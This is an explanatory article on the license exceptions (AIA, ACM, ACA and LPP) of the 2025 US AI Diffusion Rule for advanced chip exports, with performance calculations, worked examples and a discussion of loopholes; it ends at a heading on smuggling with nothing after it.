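# The License Exceptions of the US AI Diffusion Rule: AIA, ACM, ACA and LPP

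## What the rule required and which exceptions it offered

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was a US regulation on the export of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls on commercial and dual-use goods, published it on January 15, 2025. The rule required a license to send the most powerful chips to any country. It also offered four standing permissions, called license exceptions, for trade that BIS considered low-risk. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, and kept one of the exceptions.

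### Licenses and license exceptions

An export license is BIS's permission for a particular sale. The exporter applies by listing the goods, quantity and buyer, then waits for a decision. BIS issues licenses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but most goods can go to most places without one. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the destination, the buyer, the use and the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that ties the item to a set of controls.

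A license exception in the EAR lets an exporter ship an item without the license it would otherwise need, if stated conditions are met. The exporter judges whether the sale meets those conditions and usually ships without waiting for BIS. The exporter also bears the risk of misjudging, since a shipment that fails a condition is an unlicensed export.

An exception therefore matters only where a license is required. Under the controls that BIS wrote in October 2023, chips in the class of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, needed a license for certain groups of countries that raised security concerns. Poland was in none of these groups, so an exporter could ship an H100 to a data center there without a license or an exception. Once the requirement became worldwide, the same shipment needed one or the other. For much of the world, the exceptions of 2025 would have restored part of the freedom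 to export that the same rule took away.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the exceptions took effect on publication so that companies able to move quickly could use them, but companies didn't have to comply with the rest of the rule until four months later. During those four months, the exceptions could help only with sales that already needed a license under the older controls.

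### Which chips needed a license

The worldwide license requirement applied to chips under ECCN 3A090.a, to computers and circuit boards containing them under ECCN 4A090.a, and to related products with the suffix ".z" in other ECCNs. It covered exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country. BIS also gave worldwide reach to its foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to chips that foreign plants make with US technology. A chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Brazil could therefore fall under the requirement without passing through the United States.

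Under the new ECCN 4E091, the rule separately required a license for the model weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Model weights are the numerical parameters that result from training a model.

Whether a chip falls under 3A090.a depends on its total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power. A chip is covered if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimeters, so the density test covers smaller chips that pack a lot of computing into little silicon. The density test does not apply to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, which are controlled only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

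BIS defined the measure as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers' data sheets count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore multiply the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length. Including the bit length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, higher-precision arithmetic on one scale, so 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

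For the H100 there is a trap. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the SXM version, the one that goes into large AI servers, and marks the figure with an asterisk. A version of the sheet with rounded numbers, NVIDIA (2024), has the footnote: figures with an asterisk assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, and are half as large without it. TPP counts only the figure without sparsity. So:

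- 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second
- 1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figures give the same result (989.5 × 16), and the 64-bit figure gives a much lower one (67 × 64 = 4,288), so the H100 SXM's figure is 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. An exporter who overlooked the asterisk would calculate 31,664 and think every limit in the rule allowed half as many chips as it did. The slower PCIe version of the H100, which plugs into ordinary servers, comes to 12,104 by the same method. Quantities below in "H100-equivalents" use the SXM figure.

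### Three groups of countries

The difficulty of getting a license and the exceptions available depended on where the buyer was located and where its parent company was headquartered. BIS sorted the world into three groups. Lawyers came to call these groups tiers, as Morrison Foerster does in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

The allied countries (Tier 1) were the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose the partners because their governments had taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology and their firms could be expected to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. License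 applications for these countries had a presumption of approval.

Tier 3, the most restricted group, consisted of the arms-embargoed destinations in the EAR's Country Group D:5, including China and Russia, together with Macau. BIS kept its existing strict rules for them, with a presumption of denial. The presumption also covered companies from these destinations operating elsewhere, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia was treated as Chinese.

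Every other country belonged to the middle group (Tier 2). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number at approximately 120. Poland, Israel, India and Singapore were all among them. This is where the rule changed most, because BIS would now presume approval only up to a country allocation, a cap on licensed chips of 790,000,000 TPP per country for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. In H100s:

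790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The cap of about 49,900 H100-equivalents was the same for India as for Luxembourg. It applied to the total installed over the three years and did not renew annually. Chips that broke down, got lost or left the country were subtracted from the total, and chips that had arrived before 2025 were not counted. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would review further applications under a policy of denial. A government that gave the US suitable security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100%, to about 99,800 H100-equivalents, but no country was listed as having done so when the rule came out.

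### What BIS wanted from the exceptions

Earlier controls had dealt with small numbers of chips reaching particular countries. In the 2025 rule, BIS turned to large numbers reaching almost anyone. It reasoned that training the most advanced models takes big clusters of chips, and that clusters are easier to control than models because someone who steals model weights can copy them and send them anywhere at once. BIS wanted the largest clusters to be in places with a comparatively low risk of theft or diversion, and it wanted to review sales that could be used to build them elsewhere. It also wanted ordinary commerce in chips and models to continue "largely unimpeded", and the exceptions were its main means of allowing this.

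BIS said it applied the license requirement even to allies and small orders because Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips. With a requirement everywhere, BIS could see where chips went and could attach conditions even to sales it meant to allow. This is reasonable, but it adds a burden, since a sale under an exception still has conditions to check and often paperwork to file, where before there may have been none. BIS expected that burden to be small. It estimated that the whole rule would lead to 800 additional submissions and said that license exceptions rarely require any. That is less true of the new exceptions, since two of them involve certificates that go to BIS.

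### Three new exceptions and one wider one

The new exceptions were these:

- **Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)**, for buyers in allied countries with allied ownership. It was also the only exception for model weights.
- **Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)**, for private companies that develop, produce or store the chips and the computers built from them.
- **Low Processing Performance (LPP)**, for small orders.

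Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) was older, dating from April 4, 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) took effect. Until then, a single exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), had covered less sensitive chips, including powerful ones that were not meant for data centers. BIS limited NAC to exports to arms-embargoed destinations and their companies, and created ACA for exports to the other countries then under the chip controls (Country Groups D:1 and D:4). Exporters must notify BIS before using NAC, but not ACA.

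In January 2025 BIS replaced "D:1 or D:4" in the text of ACA with "any destination worldwide", but still excluded arms-embargoed destinations and their companies. The change followed from the new requirement. Without the change, a powerful gaming graphics card could have gone to Vietnam under ACA, while the same card would have needed another authorization to go to Poland.

ACA is an existing exception that is sometimes mistaken for a fourth new one, and the rule's preamble is a likely source of the mistake. Immediately after listing the three new exceptions, the preamble calls ACA "Advanced Compute Authorization", which appears to combine the names of AIA and ACM. Elsewhere it uses the correct name and describes the change to ACA as an expansion of the countries covered.

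### The exporter's questions, in order

An exporter with an order in hand could have worked through five questions and stopped at the first that settled the matter.

| Question | Answer | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip? | Below the 3A090.a thresholds | No worldwide license requirement, though older regional controls may apply |
| | 4,800 TPP or more, but not designed or marketed for data centers | ACA, unless the destination or the buyer's headquarters is arms-embargoed |
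| | A data-center chip under 3A090.a | Next question |
| Where to? | An arms-embargoed destination | License, with a presumption of denial |
| | Anywhere else | Next question |
| Who owns the buyer? | A company with headquarters in an arms-embargoed destination | License, with a presumption of denial |
| | An allied company, for delivery in an allied country | AIA |
| | Anyone else | Next question |
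| For what use? | A private company's development, production or storage of chips or computers | ACM |
| | Running or training AI, or any other use | Next question |
| How many? | Up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for one owner, about 1,700 H100-equivalents | LPP |
| | More | Validated end-user status or an ordinary license |

Validated end-user status gave advance approval to companies that own the chips in data centers, through either a universal or a national authorization. Companies from allied countries could apply for a universal authorization, which covered data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed destinations. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in allied countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Other companies, unless they had their headquarters in an arms-embargoed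 destination, could apply for a national authorization, which covered one country at a time. Its ceiling for each company in each country rose from 633,000,000 TPP (about 40,000 H100-equivalents) in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 TPP (about 320,000) in 2027. BIS set these ceilings to stay roughly a year behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

Chips for validated end users did not count toward the country allocation, according to BIS's public page. By 2027, one company with a national authorization could therefore have held more than six times its country's allocation. BIS intended the small allocation to push large buyers toward validated end user status, which carried strict security requirements.

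Everyone else needed an ordinary license. The application had to include a purchase order for the actual quantity, and the license generally lasted one year. Suppose a Polish cloud company without validated status wanted 3,000 H100s for its own data center near Warsaw. ACA, AIA and ACM would not have applied, because the H100 is a data-center chip, Poland is in the middle group, the owner is Polish, and the chips would be used to run AI. The order comes to 47,496,000 TPP, which exceeds LPP's annual limit. The exporter would have had to apply for a license, and approval of the full order would have used about 6% of Poland's allocation through 2027.

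## Exceptions by destination, use and type of chip: AIA, ACM and ACA

A German company buying the same 3,000 H100s for a data center in Germany would have needed no license, because AIA covered sales of any quantity to allied companies in allied countries. The exceptions for manufacturers (ACM) and for chips outside the data-center market (ACA) had no quantity limit either. The exporter had to correctly determine the buyer's ownership for AIA, the buyer's purpose for ACM and the chip's intended market for ACA.

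### Who could buy under AIA

In August 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed the terms of AIA under *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. The buyer and any ultimate parent company had to be located and headquartered in allied countries, though not necessarily the same one. For example, a London company with a Japanese parent could have taken delivery in Spain.

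"Buyer" here means the ultimate consignee, which for AIA is whoever owns the chips. A company that put its own servers in a rented hall had to qualify, but its landlord did not. An American cloud company could not use AIA for its data center in Warsaw, because Poland was outside the allied group. A Polish-owned company in Berlin could not use it either, because its parent was Polish.

This was much stricter than the earlier controls, under which a foreign parent mattered only if it came from an arms-embargoed destination. Without the stricter test, a company from the middle group could have bought as many chips as it liked through a German subsidiary. The argument for preventing such purchases is weaker than it is for a Chinese parent, since the chips would have stayed in Germany under German law. But a parent can use chips remotely, and keeping them in Germany does little to prevent that.

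### What the exporter had to do

Once the exporter had established that the buyer qualified, four steps remained:

1. Give the buyer the ECCN of each item. The exporter did not have to repeat this for later shipments of the same item unless the ECCN changed.
2. Get a signed certification from the buyer. Each buyer gave this once.
3. Email the certification to BIS before the first shipment, if the buyer's cumulative total reached 253,000,000 TPP.
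4. Tell the buyer in writing, with every shipment, which items were coming under AIA. An email was enough.

The filing threshold was about 16,000 H100-equivalents (253,000,000 ÷ 15,832). Below it, the exporter still needed the certification but kept it on file. AIA did not require BIS to approve the certification, so the exporter could start shipping once it had filed.

In the certification the buyer acknowledged that the items came under AIA and promised not to do any of the following without BIS's permission:

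- send the items to an end use or end user that part 744 of the EAR prohibits (part 744 contains the restrictions on weapons programs and blacklisted companies, among others);
- pass the items on to a company located outside the allied countries, or with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside them;
- rent out computing power to such a company for training AI models controlled under ECCN 4E091.

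AIA set no security standard for the building that housed the chips and did not require the buyer to report on their use afterwards. BIS relied on the promises and on allied governments.

The promise about renting mattered most to cloud companies. A German provider could have rented chips to a Brazilian company to run a chatbot or train a modest model, but not for a model covered by 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in the rule's preamble that 4E091 covers closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations. BIS excluded closed models weaker than the best openly published one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

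How much this constrained a provider depended on the size of the rental. At 16-bit precision an H100 can perform at most 989.5 trillion operations per second, so the shortest possible time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations is:

- with 20,000 H100s: 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (20,000 × 989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 5.05 million seconds, or about 58 days
- with 1,000 H100s: about 1,170 days, or more than three years

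Real training runs take longer because they operate well below the theoretical peak. A provider renting 1,000 chips to a foreign customer for a few months had little reason to worry, but one renting out 20,000 needed to know what the customer was training.

### Two orders for 20,000 H100s

Suppose a German company with a German parent orders 20,000 H100s for a data center near Frankfurt:

20,000 × 15,832 = 316,640,000 TPP

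The company meets the conditions on location, headquarters and parent, so the exporter can use AIA. The order is above 253,000,000 TPP, so the exporter emails the signed certification to BIS before the first chips leave. If the chips go out in five batches of 4,000, the exporter must notify the buyer for each batch but doesn't need a new certification. For comparison, an order of this size would have used 40% of a middle-group country's allocation for 2025 to 2027.

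If the Frankfurt company had been a subsidiary of a parent in the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to the middle group, the exporter could not have used AIA, even for the same chips in the same building. The order was also far too large for LPP, so the exporter would have needed a license under the new rule. Before 2025, this sale would not have required one.

It is unclear how BIS would have treated the application. The preamble says BIS would presume approval for end users "headquartered or located" in allied countries, which fits a company in Frankfurt. But it also puts end users with a parent from the middle group under the country allocations. The company could instead have applied for status as a national validated end user. Even the early 2025 ceiling for that status was twice the size of the order.

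### Model weights stored abroad

For model weights, AIA kept the ownership test but largely dropped the location test. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an allied country could receive controlled weights anywhere except in an arms-embargoed destination. It had to store them in a facility that met three paragraphs of the security guidelines BIS had written for validated data centers, though the facility did not need validated status. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026, to comply with those paragraphs, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

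An American developer might want to run its newest model on servers in São Paulo to give nearby customers faster responses. Copying the weights to those servers is an export. AIA would have allowed it if the facility was secure enough, but the developer would have needed universal validated status or a license to ship the chips there. No exception would have covered a Brazilian company that wanted its own copy of the weights, and BIS would have reviewed a license application with a presumption of denial. Brazilian customers could still have used the model through an app or a programming interface, because BIS placed no new restrictions on that kind of access.

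BIS granted the wider permission because it thought American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. That is a sound commercial reason, but it fits poorly with BIS's own view that weights are easier to steal. The permission's safety therefore depended heavily on the security conditions, which nobody had to meet in the first year.

### The amendment on chip designers

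On January 16, 2025, one day after publishing the Diffusion Rule, BIS narrowed AIA and ACM through another rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS was concerned about foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A designer working for a Chinese buyer could understate a chip's performance, and the foundry might have no good way to check. BIS said it had seen persistent efforts to get around the chip controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

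After the amendment, chips under 3A090.a and some related products with encryption functions qualified for AIA or ACM only if they came from an "approved" or "authorized" designer. The condition did not apply to computers under 4A090.a.

BIS listed 33 approved designers, among them Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple. A company not on the list could count as authorized if it was headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and partners, and had no parent in an arms-embargoed destination. It also had to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry would report to BIS every quarter. After April 13, 2026, the company also had to have applied for approved status, and its authorized status would expire 180 days after it applied.

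The amendment changed nothing for an order of H100s, because Nvidia is on the list. It mattered more to a foundry with an unfamiliar customer.

### ACM: chips on their way through a factory

Companies often assemble and store AI hardware outside the country where it will run. Under a worldwide license requirement, a chip might have needed one license to reach the server factory and another to reach the customer. BIS wrote ACM to limit this effect on supply chains.

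The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.28 License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* allowed a company to receive chips and computers for development, production or storage before they went on to the final user. The company, its headquarters and its ultimate parent all had to be outside the arms-embargoed destinations. The finished goods also had to be for customers outside those destinations, unless the bureau had authorized otherwise.

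ACM covered more kinds of items than AIA. It included high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips at high speed, and the technology needed to develop and produce the chips. A chip designer could therefore have used ACM to send production files to a foundry, which AIA did not allow.

The company also had to be a "private sector end user". BIS excluded any firm wholly owned or controlled by a non-US government, and it counted parents and sister companies as part of the firm. A state-controlled server maker in France could have used AIA instead, which had no such condition, but one in Malaysia would have needed a license.

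ACM did not permit training an AI model or any other use unrelated to development, production or storage. Testing a finished server was allowed, because the EAR treat testing and quality assurance as stages of production.

Exporters using ACM had to keep a system that accounted for the number of controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and update the records at least every six months. ACM required no certification and no notice to BIS, and chips sent under it did not count against the country allocation.

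Suppose a privately owned company in Mexico, a middle-group country, receives 8,000 H100s and builds them into 1,000 eight-chip servers. The chips total 126,656,000 TPP. Under ACM, they don't count against Mexico's allocation. If the exporter had needed a license, the chips would have used 16% of that allocation, even though none of them were going to stay in Mexico.

Six months later the records might show 8,000 chips in, 7,200 out and 800 still in the warehouse. ACM does not cover the sale to the final user, so each departing server needs its own authorization:

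- 400 servers (3,200 chips) go to a German-owned company in Germany under AIA. The Mexican company is now the reexporter and has to collect the certification.
- 500 servers (4,000 chips) go to a Brazilian cloud company under a license. They use 63,328,000 TPP, or 8% of Brazil's allocation.

If the Mexican company had kept the last 100 servers to train its own models, it would have needed a different authorization for that too.

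BIS would have seen only some of the shipments made under ACM. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73* (2025) explains that from January 28, 2025, exporters could enter the code C74 for ACM in the Automated Export System, the database for declaring exports from the United States. A chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese foundry to Mexico would not have appeared there. The main check on such shipments was the companies' own records, which they did not have to submit.

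### The temporary license before ACM

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used a similar idea before, though for different countries. When it first restricted advanced chips to China in October 2022, it also issued a temporary general license. A general license, like a license exception, is open to anyone who meets its terms. This one let companies from outside a list of higher-risk countries continue to assemble, inspect, test and distribute the controlled items in China, provided the items were destined for use elsewhere. BIS said it wanted to minimize the short-term impact on the supply chain.

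In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security renewed the arrangement through the end of 2025. A later notice, *REVISION BIS LICENSE TYPE C65*, added high-bandwidth memory. The terms were in General Order No. 4 of the EAR, which CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, listed only as "Reserved" by May 2026.

ACM also distinguished goods passing through a factory from goods delivered to a country, and it applied this principle nearly everywhere else. It had no expiry date, and it also covered development and storage. But it excluded China, where the temporary license had applied, so companies that assembled hardware there could not use it as a substitute. ACM is the new exception that BIS kept in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

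### ACA: powerful chips for other markets

ACA began as part of Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which BIS created in an October 2023 rule. The same rule introduced an exemption for consumer chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

In March 2024, the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68 (NAC)* (2024) gave separate export filing codes to sales that required notice to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and sales that did not. BIS split the two kinds of sale in April, and in August *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024) renamed the second code, C68, for ACA.

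ACA required much less of an exporter than NAC does. NAC requires a notification at least 25 days before shipping, and BIS can respond that the sale needs a license. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) reported that a single notification could cover several shipments of the same item to the same buyer. Under ACA, the exporter needed a written purchase order, except for commercial samples, and still could not sell for the end uses or to the end users that part 744 prohibits.

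*§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), excludes a chip from ACA if it is designed or marketed for data centers and also meets the 3A090.a thresholds. An H100 meets both conditions. A gaming card above 4,800 TPP remains eligible, and so does a weaker data-center chip under ECCN 3A090.b, such as one with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a performance density between 1.6 and 5.92. BIS did not extend the license requirement for the weaker chips worldwide in 2025, so widening ACA mattered for the gaming card but not for them.

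Imagine a gaming card that performs 650 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. Its score is 650 × 8 = 5,200 TPP, which puts it under 3A090.a. The change of January 2025 would have affected it as follows:

| Where the card goes | Before the Diffusion Rule | Under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Vietnamese retailer in Vietnam | ACA | ACA |
| A Polish retailer in Poland | No license required | ACA |
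| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Poland | NAC, with notice to BIS | NAC, with notice to BIS |
| A retailer in China | NAC, with notice to BIS | NAC, with notice to BIS |
| From one Chinese company to another within China | ACA | ACA |

Only the Polish retailer's position changes, and the exporter just has to add a purchase order, which it would normally have anyway. BIS used ACA for resales inside China, as in the last row, because NAC applies only to exports and reexports.

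Eligibility depends on how the maker designs and markets the card, not on what the buyer plans to do with it. A Polish company could have ordered 5,000 of these cards and put them all in one data center, and ACA would have required neither a certification nor a report to BIS. Their combined TPP would have been 26,000,000, about as much as 1,640 H100s. Gaming cards generally have less memory than data-center chips and slower connections to one another, so they are poorly suited to training very large models. BIS still did not regard the risk as negligible. In the same January 2025 rule, it began asking exporters using NAC, but not those using ACA, about the card's memory bandwidth, whether the buyer would combine the cards into a cluster, how powerful the cluster would be and who would use it.

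## Small orders: the Low Processing Performance exception

A Polish university that wanted H100s to run AI could not have used AIA, ACM or ACA. Low Processing Performance (LPP) was for buyers like this one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, each owner could receive chips totaling up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without a license. In H100s:

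26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699

BIS considered this amount well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. Even running at their theoretical peak speed, 1,699 H100s would take about 688 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which BIS began to control model weights.

### Which buyers qualified

The buyer could be a government body or a company, in any country outside the arms-embargoed group. A Polish-owned company in Berlin, which did not qualify for AIA, could have bought 1,699 H100s a year under LPP. The exception covered chips and the boards and computers built from them, but not model weights, separately sold high-bandwidth memory or production technology.

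Buyers in arms-embargoed destinations, or with their headquarters or ultimate parent there, could not use LPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists Iraq, Lebanon and Cambodia in this group alongside China and Russia, so a hospital in Beirut would have needed a license for a single H100. As with the other exceptions, exporters also had to comply with the prohibitions in part 744.

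The ownership test would have excluded Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, as saying that such subsidiaries could buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a license after BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce license requirements for these subsidiaries.

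LPP loosened the rules for some countries. Buyers in many Middle Eastern and Central Asian countries had previously needed a license for any quantity, as Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) pointed out in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. These buyers could benefit from LPP immediately. *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security notice dated January 29, gave exporters a code for declaring LPP shipments.

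### One limit for each owner

The limit applied to total deliveries from all sellers. For LPP, BIS defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent entity that owns the chips, so a corporation's subsidiaries in Poland, Chile and Kenya would have shared one limit. BIS did not explain in § 740.29 whether a government counts as the parent of its public universities. If a government does count, all the state universities in a country would have had to share 1,699 H100s a year.

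BIS limited what an owner received each calendar year, not what it had installed. An owner could therefore have received 1,699 H100s in December and the same number a few weeks later, and could have accumulated 5,097 by early 2027.

LPP orders did not count against the country allocation. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet released with the rule, confirmed this. It also stated that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. It gave no percentage, and these orders may still have made up a minority of chips, since one order for 20,000 H100s contains as many chips as 200 orders for 100 each. The fact sheet also loosely described the limit as roughly 1,700 chips per order, although the limit applied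 to a buyer's total for the whole year.

Owners headquartered in allied countries, which included Germany but not Poland, could also choose to count chips against the limit of a different organization that would operate them. Suppose a German leasing company owns 1,000 H100s that a university runs in Brazil and another 1,000 that a hospital runs in Kenya. The 2,000 chips together would exceed the company's own limit. If it counts them against the two operators' limits instead, it uses none of its own, and each operator has room for 699 more.

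BIS did not mention this option in the preamble's summary of LPP, and § 740.29 set no ownership test for the operator. BIS also did not require the operator to sign anything, so it is hard to see how an exporter would have known whether the operator's limit was already used up.

### Direct sales and paperwork

LPP did not authorize transfers within a country, and in the preamble the Bureau of Industry and Security ruled out sales through distributors. A university that normally bought its servers from a dealer in Warsaw would therefore have had to order directly from a seller outside Poland. A freight forwarder could still have handled the delivery, because § 740.29 allows shipments to pass through intermediaries on their way to the owner.

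The paperwork was as follows:

| When | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| Before using LPP | Exporter | Gets a signed certification from the buyer |
| Before a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more | Exporter | Emails BIS a notice |
| Within 30 days after shipping | Exporter | Emails BIS a copy of the certification |
| On receiving the shipment that uses up the annual limit | Buyer | Emails BIS a report |

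The exporter did not have to wait for a reply to any of these emails. Exporters had to give advance notice of shipments of more than about 202 H100s (3,200,000 ÷ 15,832). BIS set this threshold per shipment, so an exporter could have sent a full year's 1,699 H100s in nine batches without giving advance notice.

In the certification, the buyer acknowledged that the goods were being shipped under LPP and promised not to transfer them to any user or for any use that part 744 prohibits. The buyer also stated that it had received less than 26,900,000 TPP under LPP so far that year. Unlike a buyer under AIA, it made no promise about renting out computing power.

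BIS's template for the certification has a serious gap. The buyer describes the goods in general terms and gives their ECCNs but does not enter a quantity, so BIS could not have added up a buyer's purchases from the certifications alone. According to the preamble, the buyer would also certify that the new order kept it within the limit, but the template does not include that statement.

### A Polish university's two orders

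Suppose a Polish university with no parent organization buys 1,000 H100s from an American seller in March. These come to 15,832,000 TPP. In September it wants 800 more from a seller in Taiwan:

- Remaining limit: 26,900,000 − 15,832,000 = 11,068,000 TPP
- H100s that fit: 11,068,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 699

The Taiwanese seller can ship 699 H100s under LPP. For the other 101, the university can wait until January, when its new limit begins, or the seller can apply for a license. That license would use about 0.2% of Poland's allocation through 2027.

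If each seller ships everything at once, both must notify BIS beforehand and submit the university's certification afterward. The Taiwanese seller should also ask how many chips the university has already received. In September the university can truthfully sign BIS's template, because it hasn't yet received 26,900,000 TPP. A seller relying only on that signature could ship all 800 chips and exceed the limit without realizing it.

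Read literally, § 740.29 requires the university itself to report only once it has received the full 26,900,000 TPP. After 1,699 H100s it has received 26,898,568 TPP, which is 1,432 short of that limit. Every chip under 3A090.a has a TPP of at least 1,600, so the university cannot receive another one under LPP that year and does not reach the amount that triggers its report.

### The same limit in newer chips

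BIS set the limit in TPP, so it allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the limit as about 742 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 449 GB300s. The B200 figure seems slightly low. CSIS converts 50,000 H100s into about 21,988 B200s, which implies roughly 36,000 TPP per B200 and a limit of 747 chips. The same method gives about 60,000 TPP for a GB300.

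| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips in a year | Most chips in a shipment without advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,699 | 202 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 747 | 88 |
| GB300 | about 60,000 | 448 | 53 |

The total computing power is nearly the same in each row. A hospital that needs a fixed amount to analyze its scans would lose nothing by buying newer chips, but a company trying to keep up with foreign competitors would gradually fall behind, because BIS scheduled no increase in the LPP limit. BIS did plan to raise the ceiling for national validated end users eightfold by 2027. CSIS estimated that the LPP limit would allow only about 217 chips of the 2027 generation, assuming hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, but cautioned that future gains were uncertain.

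### Was the limit too high?

LPP could have undermined the country allocation:

30 owners × 26,900,000 = 807,000,000 TPP

That is more than the 790,000,000 TPP allocated to a country for three years. Thirty separately owned buyers could have received it in one year, or ten could have received it by buying up to the limit every year from 2025 to 2027. Section 740.29 did not prevent them from putting their chips in the same data center.

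A legitimate version of this might not have worried BIS, which had already accepted that small owners could buy outside the allocation. The greater concern was that smugglers would set up companies to buy chips and send them on to China. Patel and colleagues called LPP "the loophole" for this reason. They acknowledged the argument that most shipments fell below the limit, but replied that many smugglers might also be buying in small quantities. They wrote that Huawei had used a complicated web of shell companies to obtain other restricted technology, and they expected the US government to have trouble preventing the same thing here.

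Anthropic, the US developer of the AI model Claude, supported the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) but asked for a lower LPP limit. It valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million. It accepted that the threshold served legitimate commercial purposes, and it did not propose a new figure but recommended that the End-User Review Committee, a group of US agencies, choose one. The company had made a similar request in March, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). It also had a commercial interest in the outcome because American AI labs were short of chips, as its comment noted.

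BIS counted a single owner's purchases in a year together, so two purchases just under the limit would have broken the rule. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published the day after the comment, was therefore not quite right to warn that people could avoid scrutiny by making multiple purchases just under the limit. A smuggler would have needed several companies that appeared to be unrelated, or a buyer willing to sign a false certification.

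Some officials in the new Trump administration also wanted a lower limit. Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025), in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China*, reported this in February without giving a number. In spring 2025, Freifeld's Reuters article *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules* reported that officials were considering limiting the exception to orders under the equivalent of 500 H100s. This figure came from one unnamed source, and the plans were still under discussion. After the administration announced that it would drop the rule, the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* raised the possibility of a replacement with no exception for small volumes.

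With a limit of 500 H100s per owner per year, matching a country allocation in one year would have taken about 100 buyers instead of 30. Large-scale smuggling through LPP would have taken more work, but the limit would also have affected honest buyers, who could each have bought only 219 B200s a year.

### What is known about smuggling

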